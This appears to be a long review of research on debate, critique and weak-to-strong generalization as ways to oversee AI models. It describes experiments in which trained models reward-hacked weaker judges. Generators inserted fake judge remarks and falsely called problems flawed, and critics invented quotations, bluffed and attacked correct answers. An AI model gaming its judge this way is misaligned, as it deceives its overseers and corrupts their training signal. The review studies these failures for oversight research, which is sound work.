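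This is probably the best evidence so far that hearing both sides helps people who don't know a subject, but the improvement is modest. A *p* of 0.59 corresponds to 0.17, compared with 0.76 for Khan and colleagues' human judges, who could see quotations from the story.

The row for people with a false general belief matters even more for training. These people learned the most from the debates but were still wrong more often than right, so a model rewarded based on their judgments would get more reward for the false statement.

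Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned from the debates about more than the statements in dispute. Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then judged a different pair on the same subject. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, almost the same final score as the main group, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The questions were simple and factual, and most could be answered in one sentence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about questions that need a long chain of reasoning, such as the ice-cube problem with its air bubble. The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA's pages, but no specialist checked them.

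### Adding more judges

The highest score in the study came from voting. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group as one judge. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when they weighted each vote by the person's confidence. They formed the groups afterwards from existing answers, so these results don't separately confirm that debate works.

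A majority of three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would be right about 63% of the time, so the voting result is what we would expect from the individual answers. As is usual with voting, groups did worse when most members had started with a false general belief. After the debate with simple voting, these groups were right 42% of the time, compared with 83% for groups in which most members had started with a true one.

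Discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Models as judges

The results were less consistent when models were the judges. Without arguments, most of them chose the true statement far more often than people did, presumably because the facts were in their training data. A debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may have been due to chance.

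Carro and colleagues then instructed model judges to hold a true or false general belief, to imitate the two groups of people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro still improved, by seven and ten points respectively. In Claude Sonnet 4, debate strengthened the model's assigned belief, whether true or false. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. The judges had instructions both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if given strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its belief may have been following the first instruction, so these results are weaker evidence than those from people.

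Requiring judges to agree can lower accuracy when they share the same weaknesses. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. A judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and invented personalities. The researchers changed the models and personalities together, so they can't tell which caused the improvement.

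The study's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, but this is too sweeping because several of them did. The results do not show why debate helps some models but not others.

### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation based on tests with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. A strong model, the proposer, gave an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as the critic and could agree or disagree with the proposer. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer in both conditions.

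They measured judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For each kind of answer, F1 combines how often the judge is right when she uses that label with the share of such answers she finds, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, the average of 0.86 for right answers and zero for wrong ones. Like *J*, macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge who simply trusts the model.

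Elasky and colleagues also reviewed the judges' written reasoning. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking instead of repeating what it had been told.

| Expert and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
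| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, but was still significant. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. The judges in those two pairings also checked less when there was a critic, and summarised what it wrote as if it were testimony.

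Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is the better classifier and the judge checks its claims. In their experiments, these two conditions always held or failed together, so the results don't show which one matters more. They warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that the successful pairings involved the most capable models.

Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. Accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one.

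The back-and-forth of debate rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, a second proposer was not an adequate substitute for the critic, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more text to read. If this holds elsewhere, developers could get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique. It may not hold for training, where the prospect of a rebuttal might change how a proposer argues.

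A critic can help a judge who couldn't solve the problem alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the stronger Gemini model solved 62.5%. Flash still became a much better judge with a critic's help. The critic could point to a square in the grid that didn't fit the proposed rule, and Flash could check that square. In a programming problem, the critic could name an input on which the program would fail, and the judge could work through the program with that input. These are exoteric statements in Goldman's sense, which a novice may be able to check.

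A critic from the field would almost always be a better classifier than a judge with no background, so the judge would easily meet the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions. She would struggle to meet the other, because if the critic says that an answer about quantum chemistry ignores spin-orbit coupling, she can't check whether this is true or whether it matters.

### Experts who try to agree

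If the judge can't settle a dispute, the experts might be able to settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed this idea from human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models start with different answers and both try to find the right one. In each round, they read each other's arguments and identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

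Jiang and colleagues tested this on GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions, using only cases where one of the two starting answers was right. With the method, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate, which is about what random guessing between the two answers would give. The gain reached 27.5 points in some conditions, and the researchers report that the method helped most when the judge was much weaker than the experts.

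Their theory explains why. If a weak judge almost always accepts an answer on which both experts agree, her accuracy is roughly

P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is her chance of picking the right answer when they still disagree. In an ordinary debate the experts may not change sides, so they always disagree and her accuracy is just *q*. Suppose that in the cooperative version the experts settle on the right answer in 40% of cases, on the wrong answer in 20%, and still disagree in the other 40%. A judge with *q* = 0.5 improves from 50% to 60%. A judge with *q* = 0.8 gets worse, falling from 80% to 72%, because she now accepts wrong answers that she would often have rejected.

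If *q* is the same in every case, cooperation beats debate whenever the experts' agreements are right more often than the judge would be. This condition is easy to meet when the judge is guessing, but most of the improvement then comes from the experts and very little from the judge.

This is a good way to get an answer from two honest experts, but it seems less suitable as a source of reward. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both methods. If experts earn a reward whenever the judge accepts their joint answer, and she accepts nearly anything they agree on, they can earn it by agreeing on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues also excluded cases where both starting answers were wrong, which a developer has no way to do.

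### Arguments with nothing to check

In the experiments where debate helped most, the judge had something she could check for herself, such as a quotation, a grid or an input to a program. Carro and colleagues' participants had nothing to check and were not allowed to look anything up. They improved by about ten points anyway, so something in the arguments must have helped them tell which side was right.

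Judges may sometimes have relied on a fact they half remembered. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while its opponent had to maintain that nobody had built such an aircraft successfully. A reader who has heard of Concorde can reject the opponent's claim without knowing anything about American aviation policy. Fewer readers could reject a false claim about mirror-image molecules this way.

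The false side may also have argued less well. Carro and several of the same colleagues had reported in 2025 that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. Claude Opus 4.5 almost certainly knew that Concorde had flown, so the copy assigned to the false statement had to argue against its own knowledge. If readers picked up on this, they were learning from the debate what the model believed. That is useful when the model knows the right answer and one of its samples says something else. But if the model has a misconception, the copy defending the truth has to argue against its own belief, and the debate may then favour the wrong answer. A judge without the background can't tell whether the model knows the right answer or has a misconception.

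Carro and colleagues' experiment could hardly have shown that debate can correct the model, because its questions were about established facts that a leading model would know. Testing this would take questions that the debaters usually get wrong but the experimenters can answer. Until someone runs that test, the ten-point improvement is evidence only that debate can pass on knowledge the model already has.

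In the meantime, developers could use only the picks that judges are most confident about. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with at least 85% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, although this discarded nearly three quarters of the answers. The value of being right would then rise from 0.23 to 0.50. It matters that these judges had heard both sides, because after consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, more than after debate, while their accuracy stayed at about chance.

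## Can a model be trained on such judgements without learning to fool the judge?

Most of the experiments described so far measured judges on a fixed set of answers, from models that weren't rewarded for winning. If the judge's verdicts become the reward, training changes the answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers. Of the model's wrong answers, 95% are plain mistakes, which she accepts 10% of the time, and 5% contain a device that raises her acceptance rate to 90%. She accepts 14% of the wrong answers overall, so her *J* is 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76. But if the model learns to use the device in every wrong answer, the same judge accepts 90% of them, and her *J* falls to zero.

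To find out whether a model learns to fool its judge, researchers have to train it on the judge's verdicts and compare its answers with the ground truth during training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did part of this by training a small model to win debates about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only in quotations. After training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge unopposed brought no such improvement. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could improve the arguments but not the choice of answer.

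### Training against a critic

Kenton and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems similar to those in an American school competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where a program checked the answers and supplied the reward.

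A generator writes a solution and receives a reward *r*, the share of the judge's eight votes that favour it. In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and writes a critique, which the judge also sees before voting. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*, so if six of the eight votes favour the solution, the generator receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model plays both roles and learns from both.

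Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. If *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the same for wrong solutions, then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with correctness. It always has the same sign as *J*. An invented example with 75 right and 25 wrong solutions shows how it falls when a judge becomes too trusting:

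| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 68 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0.73 | 88% | 0.69 |
| Late in training | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |

Late in training, the judge is still right 77% of the time but now accepts nearly every answer. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as the sign of reward hacking.

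When the generator trained alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the accuracy of its solutions peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
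| Automatic check of answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The generator that trained alone learned to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Generators that faced a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but they did not develop the same tricks.

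The two peaks differ by only about two percentage points. How long the peak lasts probably matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. They wouldn't know when to stop the first kind of training, and their final model would be less than 72.6% accurate.

The evidence comes from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with automatic checks. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too confident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used training steps a quarter of the size, and only half of each batch trained the generator, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. It doesn't obviously explain why accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held.

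### Critics that fool the judge

The critic gains as much from fooling the judge as the generator does. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critics that exceeded them. This kept the game balanced, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will lead to judge-hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

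Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But the critic earned 1 − *r* whether or not the solution was right, so it learned to object almost every time. It objected either to steps the generator really had skipped or to the wording of the problem, and its quibbles about wording rarely won a majority of votes.

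Kenton and colleagues also made the judge less able to solve the problems by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critics then invented quotations from the solutions and bluffed about errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator answer the critique helped, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. With this extra turn, accuracy nearly reached the level achieved with the normal judge and a single critique. The generator's answers were full of capital letters and accusations, so the improvement did not come from a well-conducted exchange of arguments.

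Another team reported a less encouraging result from a similar experiment at about the same time. Its models also solved maths problems for a weaker judge to assess. Their accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but less than with automatic checks. However, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final message, when the model that had written it could no longer reply.

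The model's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, as long as *J*, the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, stays above zero. A judge that accepts only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones still has a *J* of 0.2.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the other team's model could already solve most of its problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones. They think this is why that team capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens (pieces of text), which made it artificially weak. Their own model still had a lot to learn about both tasks. This difference could plausibly explain the different results, but nobody has tested that, and their own critic also dominated until they limited the length of its output. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. In their review of this work, Carro and colleagues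 call preventing models from exploiting the judge an open challenge.

### Does the critic need training?

If an untrained critic is enough, developers can avoid rewarding a model for attacking correct answers. The research group Arcadia Alignment examined this without training anything. For each of 28 questions, its researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every combination. They then calculated what would happen if a player drew *n* of its options at random and kept the one that scored best. The option with rank *k* out of 50, where 50 is the best, comes out on top with probability

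(*k*/50)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/50)^*n*.

For the best option, this is 2% with one draw and 18% with ten, so a larger *n* imitates harder training.

Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding one randomly chosen critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques brought no significant further gain on programming problems, puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the generator reply improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

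This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The reason may be that picking the best of several answers to one question can't reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on all the others, a limit Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. A fixed critic may cope with the generator's ordinary mistakes but not with such a trick.

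Tricks seem to carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on automatic checks did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's votes. They conclude that skill at convincing a judge transfers to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. A remark in the judge's voice can work on any problem, whereas a method for counting arrangements helps only with some.

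### Showing the judge two solutions

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem, rewarding the one it picked with 1 and the other with 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would stop the judge from believing a wrong one. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The judge's picks efficiently trained the model to produce solutions the judge preferred, but the judge preferred them for reasons other than correctness.

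The mix of pairs may be part of the explanation. If a model is right 70% of the time and its samples are independent, both solutions are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, so in 58% of comparisons the pick can't be based on correctness. Keeping only pairs with contradictory answers would remove the cases where both are right. The experiment was preliminary, and the researchers did not examine the solutions in detail, but it is the closest anyone has come to training on the kind of choice the Habakkuk judge faces.

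### Training only on what the judge can decide

Developers could instead leave out the pairs that the judge can't decide, train the model on the easy ones, and hope that it applies what it learns about correct answers to the hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. In a related approach, weak-to-strong generalization, a weak supervisor labels everything, including questions it often gets wrong, and the developers hope that a stronger model trained on those labels won't copy the mistakes.

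Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the second approach at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They defined the performance gap recovered as

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

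If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues used the same formula but replaced the supervisor's score with that of the generator that trained alone. Their critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Rewarding the student during training for being confident in its own predictions, even against the supervisor's labels, raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing to over 40%. It was usually only about 10% on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, which is the most relevant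 task here because it is what a reward model does.

A student can outperform its supervisor if it fails to learn the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations from earlier theories, including differences in what the two models can represent and stopping training before the student learns the errors. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. For example, if a judge is right 80% of the time but has a systematic bias, a student could learn all the judge's errors and stay at 80%. With a judge who is right 70% of the time and errs at random, the student could get close to 100%.

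Missing background tends to produce systematic errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training briefly on biased labels does not lead a model to the right answers even with unlimited data. In practice, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the chatbot replies and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct answers.

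Filtering the labels is an obvious remedy. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to learn which of a weak supervisor's labels to trust, and warns that confident wrong labels can do severe damage when new examples differ from those used in training. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method in which a weak model criticises a strong model's answers, and developers keep a critique only if it leads to a correct revision. This check works in mathematics, but it requires an answer key, which the judge doesn't have.

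A judge who picks the easy pairs herself would have to rely on her confidence. A quarter of the answers that Carro and colleagues' participants gave with at least 85% confidence after a debate were wrong. If those errors came from beliefs that many people share, a model trained on such judgements can learn them.

### Learning what the judge would say

Suppose developers train a model on a judge's verdicts on 1,000 pairs of answers, and every verdict is right. The rules "pick the true answer" and "pick the answer the judge would pick" both fit every example, so the data don't favour either. If the judge instead makes a predictable mistake on 50 pairs, the first rule fits only 950 examples while the second still fits all 1,000, so training favours the second. Removing the hard pairs, where the judge makes these mistakes, makes both rules fit equally well again, but doesn't guarantee that the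 model will learn to pick the true answer.

Whether a model learns to answer correctly or to predict the judge depends on what it already represents well. Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong model already knows which answers are right, and that the labels only have to draw this knowledge out. They found that larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because a large model has trouble reproducing a small model's errors. They also warned that human errors may be easier to copy. Future models will have learned a great deal about what people believe, so predicting a human judge may be easy for them. The students in the experiments had also read many human answers to questions like those in the tests, which may have made the correct answers artificially easy to draw out.

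*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels. It looks for answers that are consistent with each other and predictable from each other. On one task where models far surpass people, human labels were right only 60% of the time, and the method made better use of what the model knew. But the method works only if the concept is one the model would find by itself. When the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

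In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else stands out more than truth. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem. They compared this easy-to-hard method with several methods that use no labels.

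When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly all the methods sorted statements from politicians and other public figures by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Their confidence was also about as high for political opinions as for maths solutions, so a developer couldn't rely on it to set aside questions with no clear answer.

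These results count against assuming that correctness will carry over from easy questions to hard ones. They don't rule it out, since Canavan and colleagues used Llama models from 2024 and, unlike Burns and colleagues, did not retrain them. Combining the easy labels with the label-free methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

### Questions without an answer key

For a question like the one about Project Habakkuk, a critic who had read the article could quote the *MythBusters* team's doubts about a full-sized ship in well under 100 words. The judge could check the quotation, so the generator would earn less reward for claiming that the design worked. This part of the result from mathematics may carry over. The word limit would be a bigger problem when the evidence is scattered through a long text, as in some of Ought's film reviews.

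The Habakkuk judge is also in a weaker position than Kenton and colleagues' judge, which could solve most problems itself. Their judge with restricted reasoning is a closer match, and it accepted invented quotations. A rule like Ought's, which forbids experts from falsifying quotations, would prevent that, but a critic could still confidently quote a true but irrelevant sentence. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder for a model judge to recognise when a question has no objective answer.

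A failing judge would also be harder to notice. In the maths experiment, the researchers had an answer key, so they could see accuracy falling while reward rose. Without the key, they would have seen only the rising reward, which also occurs when training succeeds. Someone reading the solutions would probably have noticed remarks written as if by the judge, but a plausible misreading of an article doesn't stand out like that. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

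Developers could mix in questions whose answers they know but the judge does not, and track her accuracy on those during training. Tricks spread easily from one question to another, so a habit that fools her on questions whose answers the developers don't know should often appear on the known ones too. For example, a developer who has read the Habakkuk article would notice if the model started exaggerating the role of the commanders. This check would miss a trick that works only where nobody knows the answer, such as citing evidence that no one can look up.
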